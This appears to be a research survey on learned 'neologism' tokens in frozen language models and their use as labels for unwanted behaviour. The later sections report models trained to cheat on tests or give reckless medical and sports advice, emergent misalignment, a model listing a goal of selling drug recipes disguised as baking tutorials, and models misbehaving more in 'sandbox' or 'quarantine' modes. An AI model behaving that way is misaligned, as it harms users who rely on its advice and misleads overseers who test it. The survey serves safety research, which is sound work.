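The wrong-answer token is the clearest example. Its training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect, which doesn't require brevity or garbled text. Yet Gemma described the token's answers as incomplete, with missing words or "a random assortment of characters". Gemini's summary was an instruction to use random words or strings of characters and no complete sentences. That summary scored 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.8 for the token and 7.6 for the training answers.

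A random string is a wrong answer to most questions, so the high score is unsurprising. But 127% means the description overshot the token's behaviour, which is also a mismatch. Either the description is inaccurate, or the token really does produce garbled answers and its makers failed to teach the intended concept. Measuring wrongness alone can't distinguish these cases, but measuring length and fluency as well would help.

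The token for long answers shows the opposite problem, where accurate synonyms have little of the token's effect. Gemma's synonyms for it included "lengthy" and "detailed", which describe such answers about as well as any English words could. Asking for a "lengthy" answer closed only 13% of the gap, and asking for a "detailed" one made answers slightly shorter than usual. Gemma evidently doesn't respond strongly to these words in this kind of request.

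It's also unclear how much of the long descriptions came from Gemma. As with soft prompts, the token also affected the style of the answers, which Gemini then read. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that the description for the "like" token recommended "like" as a filler word because Gemma used it constantly in those answers.

The same thing may have happened with flattery. When asked three times what the token's answers were like, Gemma once described a formal, "almost robotic" style and twice described a playful way of avoiding a direct answer. None of these descriptions mentioned compliments, though one of its replies about tone mentioned "playful admiration". But many of Gemma's replies were full of praise for the user, and Gemini's summary began with an instruction to compliment the user. The summary's score of 100% may therefore reflect Gemini's reading of the replies more than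 Gemma's description of the token.

A simple control would be to show Gemini only Gemma's answers to ordinary questions with the token, and no self-descriptions. If the instruction Gemini then wrote worked equally well, the self-descriptions would have added nothing. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when self-description works.

### Traces of the starting word

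The tokens for the three concepts about length started as copies of "accurate", and the other four started as copies of "single". These words had no obvious link to the concepts, but many of Gemma's synonyms resemble them:

| Token trained for | Starting word | Synonyms Gemma gave |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| Single sentences | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text |
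| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini |

For the words trained on short answers and on frequent use of "like", Gemma seems to have defined the starting word. The flattery list is ambiguous, because "unique" and "unrivaled" are compliments but can also describe something single. Nothing in the list for long answers is related to "accurate", so training can clearly put a new meaning into Gemma's descriptions, though the new meaning may not always replace the old one.

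This explanation is an inference from the printed lists, but the full transcripts in the appendix support it. In one answer about the "like" token, Gemma also discussed the concept of "single". In another, about the single-sentence token, it gave an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested".

The appendix doesn't test the explanation. The starting words appear in the plug-in results only because Gemma had listed them as synonyms. "Accurate" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, and "single" closed 5% for frequent "like". Part of the short-answer token's effect was probably there before training began. A better test would be to ask Gemma the same questions about an untrained copy of the starting word, and then train each concept from several starting words. If Gemma's synonyms changed with the starting word while the token's behaviour stayed the same, the synonyms would mostly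 reflect what training hadn't changed.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, ran the first of these controls on three larger models. They trained their token differently because tokens trained on "Give me a *w* answer" had mostly failed their recognition tests. The token stood for reckless advice about extreme sports and started as a copy of "thing". They asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym of the token, and asked the same about an untrained copy of "thing".

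| Model | Most common answers for the trained token | Most common answers for the untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4) | object (77), item (8), entity (4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) | object (90) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) | object (58), entity (27), item (5) |

OLMo's description of the trained token, which included "entity" and "object", came largely from the starting word, "thing". Without the control, those answers might have looked like a puzzling new machine concept. Qwen's answers had moved away from "thing" and included a few words about risk, such as "careless". Gemma's had also moved away, but not towards recklessness. The starting word therefore explains some poor self-descriptions but not all.

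### Negating and combining tokens

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested five of the tokens in new wordings, with "not", and in pairs. They compared the original tokens with others trained on sixteen wordings, six of them negative. For the negative wordings they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer for "not *w*" showed Gemma's default behaviour. For "not flattering", that was an ordinary answer rather than an insult.

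| Request | One training wording | Sixteen wordings | Sixteen wordings and norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One token, varied wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One token, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two tokens | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two tokens, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

For a negated concept, the score is 100% minus the share of the gap closed. The original tokens scored 76%, so asking for a "not *w*" answer still produced about a quarter of the unwanted behaviour. This is quite good for tokens that had never appeared with "not" in training.

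Training on more wordings helped most with new phrasings and with pairs of tokens. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since these tokens were generally trained for about ten times as many steps. The norm penalty improved every result except that for two tokens together, which fell from 76% to 54%. This drop is unexpected because in Textual Inversion a shorter embedding usually combined better with the rest of the prompt.

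### Answers that Gemini finds likely

All seven concepts came from English instructions, so English could express them. To test something closer to a machine concept, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a token for answers that were "likely" under Gemini, meaning that their average log-probability per byte of text was at least 0.03 higher than a reference answer's. They trained this token together with two others, one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers, using examples that asked for one, two or all three.

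The table shows the share of answers with each property. For comparison, the last column gives the share of likely answers when the prompt contained five examples instead of the tokens.

| Requested | Short | More numbers | Likely | Likely, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% | 52% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% | 28% |
| More numbers | 5% | 97% | 10% | 20% |
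| More numbers and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% | 11% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% | 24% |

The token produced more than twice the share of likely answers that the examples did. However, asking for a short answer produced likely ones more often (72%) than asking for a likely answer did (67%). Brevity could be a shortcut feature, especially since requests for answers both short and likely made up the largest group of training examples.

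Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues reply that requests for both numbers and likelihood rarely produced short answers. The comparison with requests for numbers alone is better evidence, because adding the "likely" token raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% while the share of short ones stayed at about 4% or 5%. The token therefore seems to mean something besides brevity. It also reduced the share of answers with more numbers from 97% to 77%, so part of its effect may have been to weaken the numbers token.

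### Tokens compared with fine-tuning

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares learned tokens with LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's original weights and trains small additions to them. The comparison used Mistral 7B and two concepts: answers under 50 words and answers suitable for young children.

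| Method | Short answers: average words | Gap closed | Child-friendly answers: score out of 10 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added request | 303 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Written instruction | 55 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Learned token | 53 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both tokens together | 82 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

LoRA's average length for short answers is misleading because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its median answer had only 76 words. Park and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and acknowledge that they didn't look for settings that suit LoRA. According to their listed settings, they also trained the child-friendly token for ten passes through the data and LoRA for five. The results show that a token can work well, but they are weak evidence that it works better than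 fine-tuning.

The token had 4,096 trainable parameters and LoRA had 3.4 million, about 830 times as many. Training the token took only about 40% less time per pass through the data, because backpropagation still has to run through the whole model.

The written instruction used to generate the training answers worked about as well as the learned token at producing short answers and better at producing child-friendly ones. A learned token may therefore offer little improvement in control for concepts that English can already express.

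Mistral's self-descriptions were mostly sensible. It gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for the first token and "childlike" and "simple" for the second, although both tokens had started as copies of "general". But it also gave "momentary" and "fleeting" for the first, which describe time rather than text length, and twice compared that token's meaning to "average", which may be another trace of the starting word. Park and colleagues print these descriptions but report no plug-in scores for them.

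## New tokens learned from definitions and from tasks

The tokens in the previous section were all learned from example answers that already showed the wanted behaviour. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried teaching a language model a new token from definitions, as people can learn a word. They take texts that define a concept and replace the concept's name with the new token throughout. Then they train only the token's embedding to improve the frozen model's next-token predictions on these texts. The method trains each embedding directly, with up to 400 passes over its definitions, whereas CoLLEGe uses a separate network to produce embeddings from a few sentences.

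With only one text, the same procedure can make the model recite it word for word. Sastre and Rosá argue that using several definitions prevents this, because one vector can't make the model recite two definitions that both begin with the token. The vector has to encode whatever helps with all the definitions, and they propose that the best such vector is the one that best captures the concept.

That last step doesn't follow from the training method. GPT-5 wrote the definitions for the two main experiments, and they share a style and a subject as well as a concept. A vector that represents "polished essay about the failings of language models" would also lower the loss, so the only way to tell what the token has come to mean is to test its effect outside the definitions.

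Sastre and Rosá ran all their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the training settings for each behaviour by trying about ten prompts, so the behaviour had some indirect influence on the training.

### A token for "hallucinations"

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that has no basis in fact. The token for it was learned from 20 paragraphs containing the word 102 times. Llama then answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions without seeing the Wikipedia articles they are based on. These questions often require combining several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers. In the table, *w* stands for this token.

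| Instruction | Correct | False | No answer | Correct, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| "Do not generate *w*" | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| "Generate *w*" | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, after all the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

Telling Llama not to generate *w* reduced false answers by 6.8 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 7.5. If Llama had dropped the same number of answers at random, false answers would have fallen by about 7.6 points and correct answers by 6.7. So the token made Llama answer less often without making it better at choosing which questions not to answer.

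"Answer less" can't be the token's whole meaning, though. "Generate *w*" also made Llama abstain more often, so some of the abstentions may come simply from having a strange instruction in the prompt. Sastre and Rosá didn't test an untrained token, which would have shown how many. But "Generate *w*" also lowered the accuracy of the answers Llama did give, from 46.7% to 34.6%. With about 500 answers in each group, that difference is too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence that the token has something to do with falsehood.

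The ordinary word "hallucinations" produced the same pattern as the token, so the problem may lie in Llama rather than in the token. To avoid false answers without also avoiding true ones, a model has to predict which of its answers would be false, and Sastre and Rosá suspect that Llama can't. In that case, even a token that meant exactly "hallucinations" would fail this test. A recognition test, using statements that Llama can already classify correctly as true or false, would help show whether the token is also defective.

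The token and the definitions often led to different results on individual questions, even though their totals in the table are almost identical. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For example, when asked which French pilot flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, Llama correctly named Charles Nungesser with the definitions but wrongly named Antoine de Saint-Exupéry with the token. A plug-in evaluation that compared only the totals would miss these differences.

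### A token for a teaching technique

Recasting is a way of correcting language learners without interrupting the conversation. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" Sastre and Rosá trained a token on eight definitions of recasting and had Llama act as a tutor. Llama replied to 306 short answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. Human annotators classified the replies.

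| Instruction | Pupil made a mistake: recast | Pupil made a mistake: explicit correction | Pupil made no mistake: either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Use the *w* technique | 62% | 26% | 54% |
| Do not use the *w* technique | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Use the recasting technique | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| The same, after all the definitions | 94% | 6% | 90% |

The rise in recasts from 23% to 62% is partly due to the rest of the sentence, which instructed Llama to use the technique "exclusively to correct mistakes". The first prompt didn't mention correction. The row with the ordinary word is a better comparison because it uses the same sentence. With that word, Llama corrected 95% of the faulty answers, but only 18% of its corrections were recasts, compared with 71% with the token. The token therefore conveys something about recasting to Llama that the technique's name doesn't.

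The negated instruction is only weak evidence that the token meant recasting. If it did, "do not use the *w* technique" should have reduced recasts most, but it reduced them by only 3 points, compared with 16 for explicit corrections. Llama seems to have treated the sentence mainly as a request not to correct mistakes.

When the pupil had made no mistake, the token raised corrections from 8% to 54%. Most of these were "recasts" that merely repeated the correct sentence. The token may therefore mean something like "restate what the pupil said". The two definitions that Sastre and Rosá print would fit this meaning quite well, because they describe how a teacher improves a faulty sentence but not what to do with a correct one. However, the ordinary word and the full definitions caused even more unnecessary corrections, so the problem may come from the definitions or the prompt rather than the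 embedding.

The token did combine better than the definitions with the rest of the prompt. Llama was also instructed to ask a follow-up question, and it did so in 98% of its replies with the token but only 63% with the definitions. For example, when a pupil correctly said "she's 14 years old", Llama with the definitions replied only "She's fourteen years old".

### A real tower and an invented one

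Sastre and Rosá also tested whether a token can carry facts. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an article about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the second article, which is 35 pages long and consistent with Uruguayan history. They gave Llama ten prompts for each token.

With the first token, Llama named the right builder and location and wrote accurate summaries. With the second, it described a large, famous tower in Montevideo but made up the builder, date and height. It was also inconsistent about the location. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about whether the writer would rather visit this tower or a famous real landmark. The sentence stopped just before the city, and Llama gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo as the next word.

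Llama needed little from the second token to get some answers right. In one analogy, it had to say what is to New York as *w* is to Montevideo. It correctly chose the Statue of Liberty, but the prompt had already mentioned Montevideo. Llama might also have described a South American landmark if Sastre and Rosá had simply asked about an "Austral Tower", a control they don't report.

They conclude that a token can "select" a concept the model already has, but that a token for a new concept gives the model a general theme and not reliable facts.

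### Selecting knowledge and storing it

A token selects knowledge when it makes the model use information already in the weights, and stores knowledge when the information is in the embedding itself. The Eiffel Tower token only needs to resemble the ordinary name closely enough for the model's layers to supply the rest. The layers can't supply the height of the Austral Tower, so the embedding has to contain it.

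*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect selection. In an idealised account, a model trained on many tasks treats its input as evidence about which task it is facing:

$$P(\tau\mid s)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\,P(s\mid\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $s$ is the prefix placed before the input, and $P(\tau)$ is the task's share of the training data. A well-chosen prefix can shift nearly all the probability to one familiar task. But if $P(\tau)$ is zero, the product is zero for every prefix, so a prefix can't teach a task that differs substantially from everything in training. A prefix often can't keep the model balanced between several tasks either.

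This seems to conflict with the finding that one vector can make a frozen model recite more than a thousand tokens. The Austral Tower's missing facts need only about 86 bits: 68 for a builder's name of four arbitrary tokens in Llama's vocabulary, 10 for a height of up to 1,000 metres, and 8 for a year from the past two centuries. Kuratov and colleagues measured a capacity of about 4,500 bits, so lack of room doesn't explain why the facts are missing.

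The tower tokens, however, had only three passes over a long article, while the other two concepts had at least 200. In Sastre and Rosá's earlier paper, *Memory Tokens* (2025), the same model needed an average of about 700 updates to memorise a single passage of 1,000 characters. A fact such as the height probably appears in only a few places, while "famous tower in Montevideo" helps to predict text throughout the article, so training would capture the theme first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a token could store with longer training.

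Even a perfectly stored text may be useless for answering questions. Llama reproduced all 60 passages in *Memory Tokens*, but Sastre and Rosá could not get it to use them for anything else without further training. Stored texts may not share a common format that a model could learn to read. Tarasov and colleagues found a set of directions in embedding space that could store 50 different passages but only about nine tokens of a new one.

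Storing a few usable facts seems possible. In *Novel-WD* (2024), a single trained prefix of 8,192 numbers usually stored one to three new facts well and up to 20 with decreasing accuracy. When the training data contained more than ten facts, the prefix had trouble learning even one. This is consistent with the Austral Tower case, where the article must contain hundreds of facts.

A careful definition of a concept often contains a condition, such as "only if the pupil made a mistake". If the model already has a concept with that condition, training can link the new token to it. If not, the token's embedding has to store the condition as a new detail, and training may capture the theme but lose the condition.

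### Tokens trained on tasks

A new token can mean a procedure, and a definition may not be enough for a model to carry it out. Berthon and colleagues instead train tokens on solved tasks and call them skill neologisms.

Berthon and colleagues first show that an ordinary word in a prompt can select the procedure a model applies. XOR compares two rows of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ, while XNOR writes 1 wherever they match. When four open models were given three worked examples of XOR, adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved their accuracy more than adding a full description did. Adding "XNOR" to examples of XNOR didn't help. Berthon and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure, since "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text. The models may also be worse at XNOR itself, as a description of it didn't help either.

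For the main experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to perform seven operations on strings of digits, alone and in combination. The operations include sorting the digits, adding 1 to each and replacing each with its parity (1 for odd, 0 for even). They then froze the model and trained tokens for two new operations. "Shift" moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. "Inverse parity" writes 0 for odd digits and 1 for even, so 472 becomes 101.

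Each skill neologism consists of 20 vectors that replace the operation's name in the problem. Its 100,000 training examples combined the new operation with up to two old ones but always left out one particular old operation. The model was then tested on combining the new operation with the one left out.

Berthon and colleagues compared skill neologisms with a soft prompt of the same size and with LoRA. Although all three methods were almost perfect on combinations from training, only the skill neologisms succeeded consistently on combinations with the missing operation. LoRA did worst, and the soft prompt was in between.

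### What unseen combinations reveal

The results for individual operations are more informative than the averages. Berthon and colleagues also trained inverse-parity tokens on problems that used only inverse parity, or that combined it with at most one other operation. The table gives the accuracy on problems that combine inverse parity with one operation the token was not trained with.

| Absent operation | Trained alone | Trained with up to one other | Trained with up to two others |
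|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | 15% | 43% | 73% |
| Sort descending | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| Add 1 | 0% | 46% | 88% |
| Subtract 1 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Leave unchanged | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| Parity | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Average | 36% | 60% | 85% |

The token trained alone may mean "write the inverse parity and ignore everything else", which would explain why it seems to combine perfectly with two operations and hardly at all with the rest. For 472, the model would then always answer 101. That is correct if the other operation leaves the digits unchanged. It is also correct if the other operation is parity, because taking the parity of 472 and then the inverse parity gives 010 and then 101, and the reverse order also ends in 101. If the other operation adds 1 to each digit, the right answer is 010 or 212, depending on the order, so 101 is wrong. It is also wrong if the other operation subtracts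 1.

This rule predicts the four scores of 99%, 95%, 0% and 0% almost exactly. It fits the sorting problems less well. For strings of two to nine digits, it would be right by luck about a quarter of the time, so the model must have made other errors there. Still, the two high scores are probably not evidence of combination. The token never occurred with another operation in training, so "do this" and "do only this" had the same loss and were as hard to tell apart as candour and brevity in the toy example.

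The shift token has a different weakness. After training on the full range of combinations, it scored between 70% and 92% with four of the absent operations, but 52% and 46% with the two kinds of sorting. Order doesn't matter for the first four, since shifting the digits and then adding 1 gives the same result as adding 1 and then shifting. Order does matter for sorting, since 472 becomes 724 if the model sorts first and 247 if it shifts first. Half the test problems used each order, so a token that worked in only one of them would score about 50%. Separate scores for the two orders would show whether this happened, but Berthon and colleagues don't report them.

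A low score can also reflect the limits of the frozen model. The fine-tuned model averaged about 94% on pairs of its original operations, so the standard for a new token is about 94% rather than 100%.

The token's initial values and its number of vectors also affected these results. The inverse-parity token normally started from the average embedding of the old operations. When it started from random numbers instead, its score with subtraction fell from 86% to 0%, but its scores with sorting hardly changed. In a separate test with addition as the absent operation, tokens needed at least five vectors to become almost perfect on the training combinations, so a single vector, the usual size of a learned token, was not enough. Accuracy on the new combination peaked at about 20 vectors and then declined.

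### Combining tokens from separate training runs

Berthon and colleagues also put the shift and inverse-parity tokens in the same problem, although the two had never appeared together in training. The model did much better with the tokens than with up to 100 worked examples of each operation in the prompt. However, these two operations are easy to combine because the result is the same whichever is applied first.

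Berthon and colleagues report a similar success in ordinary language with tokens for two forms of argument. They tested the tokens on Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model must write a short text that shows several skills at once. The prompts also included a definition and an example of each skill, so the model didn't have to get the whole meaning from the tokens.

The results in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* are less encouraging. The researchers trained separate tokens for requirements such as "answer in German" or "use 70 to 90 words", and each token alone worked about as well as the written instruction. In the harder set of combinations tested on Qwen3-8B, the model met both requirements 62% of the time with two tokens side by side, compared with 72% with written instructions. With three requirements, it met them all 33% of the time with tokens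 and 54% with written instructions. Across all the combinations of three tokens, accuracy differed by an average of 56 points between the best order and the worst.

The researchers trained one more token to stand between the others, like the word "and". This raised accuracy in the harder set to 77% for two requirements and 60% for three, even though that token's training had not included all of the requirements. The ordinary word "and" in the same place reached only 66% and 47%. The separate tokens evidently contained enough information for the frozen model to follow them together, but it couldn't reliably do so from those tokens alone.

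## Tokens that label bad behaviour during training

Developers also use tokens to label behaviour they want a model to avoid, usually because the same training examples teach something useful. For example, some programs in a training set may cheat on tests but still teach a model to write code, so deleting them would remove useful lessons. If the developer labels those programs with a token instead, the model can still learn from them while associating the cheating with the token. The developer then leaves the token out when people use the model.

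To work perfectly, the token would have to capture all of the bad behaviour and nothing else. When the token is absent, the model still cheats if the token captured too little, and loses some of the useful things it learned if the token captured too much.

### Good and bad tags

Labelling training text with tokens predates learning new tokens for frozen models. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on documents that began with control codes indicating what kind of text followed. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used two such tokens, one for good text and one for bad. They wanted to keep offensive text in the training data because filtering it out makes models less capable and can make them less robust. They labelled it from the start of training because large models are slow to forget what they have learned, which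 limits what later fine-tuning can correct.

They trained a small model with 124 million parameters from scratch. A classifier scored every sentence for offensiveness, and each sentence got the good or the bad token in front of it depending on its score. To generate text, they started the model with the good token. The average offensiveness score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without the tokens.

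The good token's meaning depends on the classifier. If the classifier tended to mark harmless slang as offensive, the model would learn to avoid slang after the good token. The final scores wouldn't show this, because Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to evaluate the output.

They also added the tokens to a model that had already finished its ordinary training. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that both tokens' embeddings started as the average of all the other embeddings plus a little random noise. Adding the tokens at this stage reduced offensive text much less than using them from the beginning. In both versions the model's weights changed along with the new embeddings, so the tokens' meaning lies partly in the weights.

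In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) use a single marker token in a similar way. They train a model to answer hazardous questions after the token and to refuse without it.

### Inoculation prompting

The label can also be an ordinary English instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. But when every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish.", the model replied in English when tested without that prompt, often still in capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish.

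Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. To keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, they added an instruction to cheat to the training prompts. They found that prompts worked better as inoculations if they produced more of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that a single number $a$ determines whether the model answers in Spanish, with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. For a Spanish training answer, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope is

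$$\frac{d}{da}(-\ln p)=-(1-p)$$

so the training pressure towards Spanish is proportional to $1-p$. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt, the pressure is 0.99. If the prompt raises that to 95%, the pressure is only 0.05.

On this account, the label must already mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by training on programs with hidden security flaws, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model becomes harmful in areas unrelated to its training data. Prompts that mentioned malice or faulty code prevented most of the misalignment, but a meaningless string and a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws had little effect.

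They also gave two labels a new meaning by training a smaller model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then used these prompts as labels for capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob." worked about as well as the plain instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice." worked less well than the instruction to use capitals. Training can therefore give a label a useful meaning, but not reliably.

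Some of a label's effect may not depend on its meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that a model can learn to show a trait only when a fixed, arbitrary training prompt is present. The prompt doesn't have to produce the trait beforehand, because the model learns the connection during fine-tuning. They also found that this dependence can suppress traits the developer wants to keep, and that varying the prompt's wording helps prevent that.

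### A quarantine token defined by documents

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning before using it as a label. They generated documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "mode" named by the token but behave normally outside it. In one document, a user mentions jaw pain and a heavy left arm. The AI blames a gym session, and a researcher notes that it would have recommended emergency care outside the mode.

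They trained all the weights of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with the same amount of older training data. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that taught it to act as an assistant. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that put the model in the token's mode.

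Without the token in the prompt, the model that had seen the documents gave risky answers to similar questions at a rate of 0.21. The rate was 0.49 for a model that had seen the same system prompts but not the documents, and for which the token's name was just ordinary text. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 0.17 and 0.41, respectively. The model that had seen the documents also kept harmless habits from the advice data, such as answering in German. But an ordinary English inoculation prompt reduced risky answers more and did about equally well on the broader tests.

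The content of the documents mattered, but less than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues trained other models on documents in which the mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or didn't change its behaviour at all. These documents lowered the rate of risky answers by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 32 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On the broader tests, the reductions were 13 and 20 points, so documents that never linked the token to misbehaviour produced about two-thirds of the benefit.

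The final fine-tuning also seems to have contributed much of the token's meaning. When O'Brien and colleagues put the token back into the prompt, misalignment rose to about the same level whatever the documents had been about. The meanings learned from the documents and from the final training stage can also combine. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning for the last stage, the model trained on the baking documents was given a prompt containing the token, and one of the goals it listed was selling drug recipes disguised as baking tutorials.

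The token's meaning also spread to similar contexts. The table shows misalignment rates when the system prompt put the model in various modes without using the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

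Before the risky fine-tuning, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 or 0.02. Evidently, the models had either learned from the documents to connect the token with a broader idea of special test environments, or learned from the fine-tuning to connect the misbehaviour with the word "mode". The results don't show which. When O'Brien and colleagues asked some of the models for a synonym of the token, "quarantine" was among the most common answers. It is a good self-description, but it's unclear how the models arrived at it, because the instructions for writing the documents had banned that word.

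Telling a model that it was *not* in the token's mode did not reliably prevent bad behaviour, and the token's presence mattered more than the negation. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on three models, each from a separate run of reinforcement learning. One misbehaved on both sets of questions, another still gave risky advice, and the third misbehaved at an intermediate rate on both sets.

More documents did not reliably help. The rates were lowest at 300 million tokens and rose at 1.8 billion, to 0.38 for risky advice and 0.26 on the broader tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn the bad behaviour in the documents more easily than the condition attached to it. If so, the result resembles that of the tutoring token, which prompted a model to recast pupils' sentences whether or not they contained a mistake.

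The results did not carry over reliably to other model sizes either. The method had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. It improved the broader results on a 550-billion-parameter model but hardly reduced risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so size itself may not be the cause.

### Training a token on contrast pairs

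Africa and Holmes introduced neologism inoculation prompting in November 2026. The method trains a new token's meaning on a frozen model, then uses the token as a label. They avoid English labels because any user can type one and bring back the behaviour. A developer can remove a new token from the vocabulary by deleting its embedding.

The method starts with about 1,000 contrast pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. In a pair about extreme sports, for example, one answer is reckless and the other is responsible. Because both answers respond to the same request, a token can't distinguish them by topic alone.

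Africa and Holmes turn the pairs into six forms of question about the token, *w*:

| Form | What the model receives | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | An answer and a request to name its distinctive behaviour | *w* if reckless, an ordinary word if not |
| Recognition | An answer and the question whether it contains *w* | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Two answers and the question which contains more *w* | A or B |
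| Counterfactual | A reckless answer and three possible changes to it | The change that would remove *w* |
| Description | An answer and a request to describe its behaviour | A sentence saying that the behaviour is *w*, if reckless |
| Directive | A request followed by "Give me a *w* answer." | The reckless answer |

Neologism learning used only the last form. Naming and description require the model to produce the token, so *w* needs an output row as well as an input row. Both start as copies of the rows for "thing". Training then minimises

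$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big]+0.1\sum_{v\in\{e,u\}}\max(0,\lVert v\rVert-m)^2$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ the right output, $e$ and $u$ the new input and output rows, and $m$ the median length of the model's existing input embeddings. The second term discourages *w* from growing much longer than an ordinary token.

After 2,000 training steps, Africa and Holmes keep the token's two rows fixed and train the model instead. They fine-tune it with LoRA on new examples of the trait, with *w* alone as the system prompt, and mix in an equal number of clean examples without the token. Both the reckless and the clean answers include some historical background, which represents the useful behaviour the model should keep. Finally, the developer removes the token's rows.

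### Recognising a trait and naming it

Africa and Holmes chose the question forms after a pilot study on two smaller Qwen models. They required a token to pass two tests on new pairs. For recognition, the model had to rank an answer with the trait above one without it at least 80% of the time. For consistency, it had to choose the same answer in at least 60% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped.

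Tokens trained only on the directive form failed in 11 of 12 cases. Those trained on questions about the trait passed for every model and concept, except in one repeat run that fell just short on consistency. This is good evidence that learning to produce a behaviour on request doesn't automatically teach a model to recognise it. The pilot didn't test how well the directive tokens produced the behaviour.

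In the main experiments with three larger models, recognition was nearly perfect for most traits, but naming was often much weaker:

| Trait and model | Recognition and comparison | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless sports or financial advice, Qwen and OLMo | 0.93–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 |
| Reckless sports or financial advice, Gemma | 0.93–1.00 | 0.44–0.65 |
| Gaming an evaluation, all three | 0.93–1.00 | 0.40–0.65 |
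| Harassment, all three | Lower | 0.44 |

To answer yes or no, the model only has to detect some difference between reckless and responsible answers. To name the trait, it has to give the new token a higher probability than every ordinary word that might describe the answer, such as "dangerous". A model may therefore be able to answer yes or no correctly without being able to name the trait.

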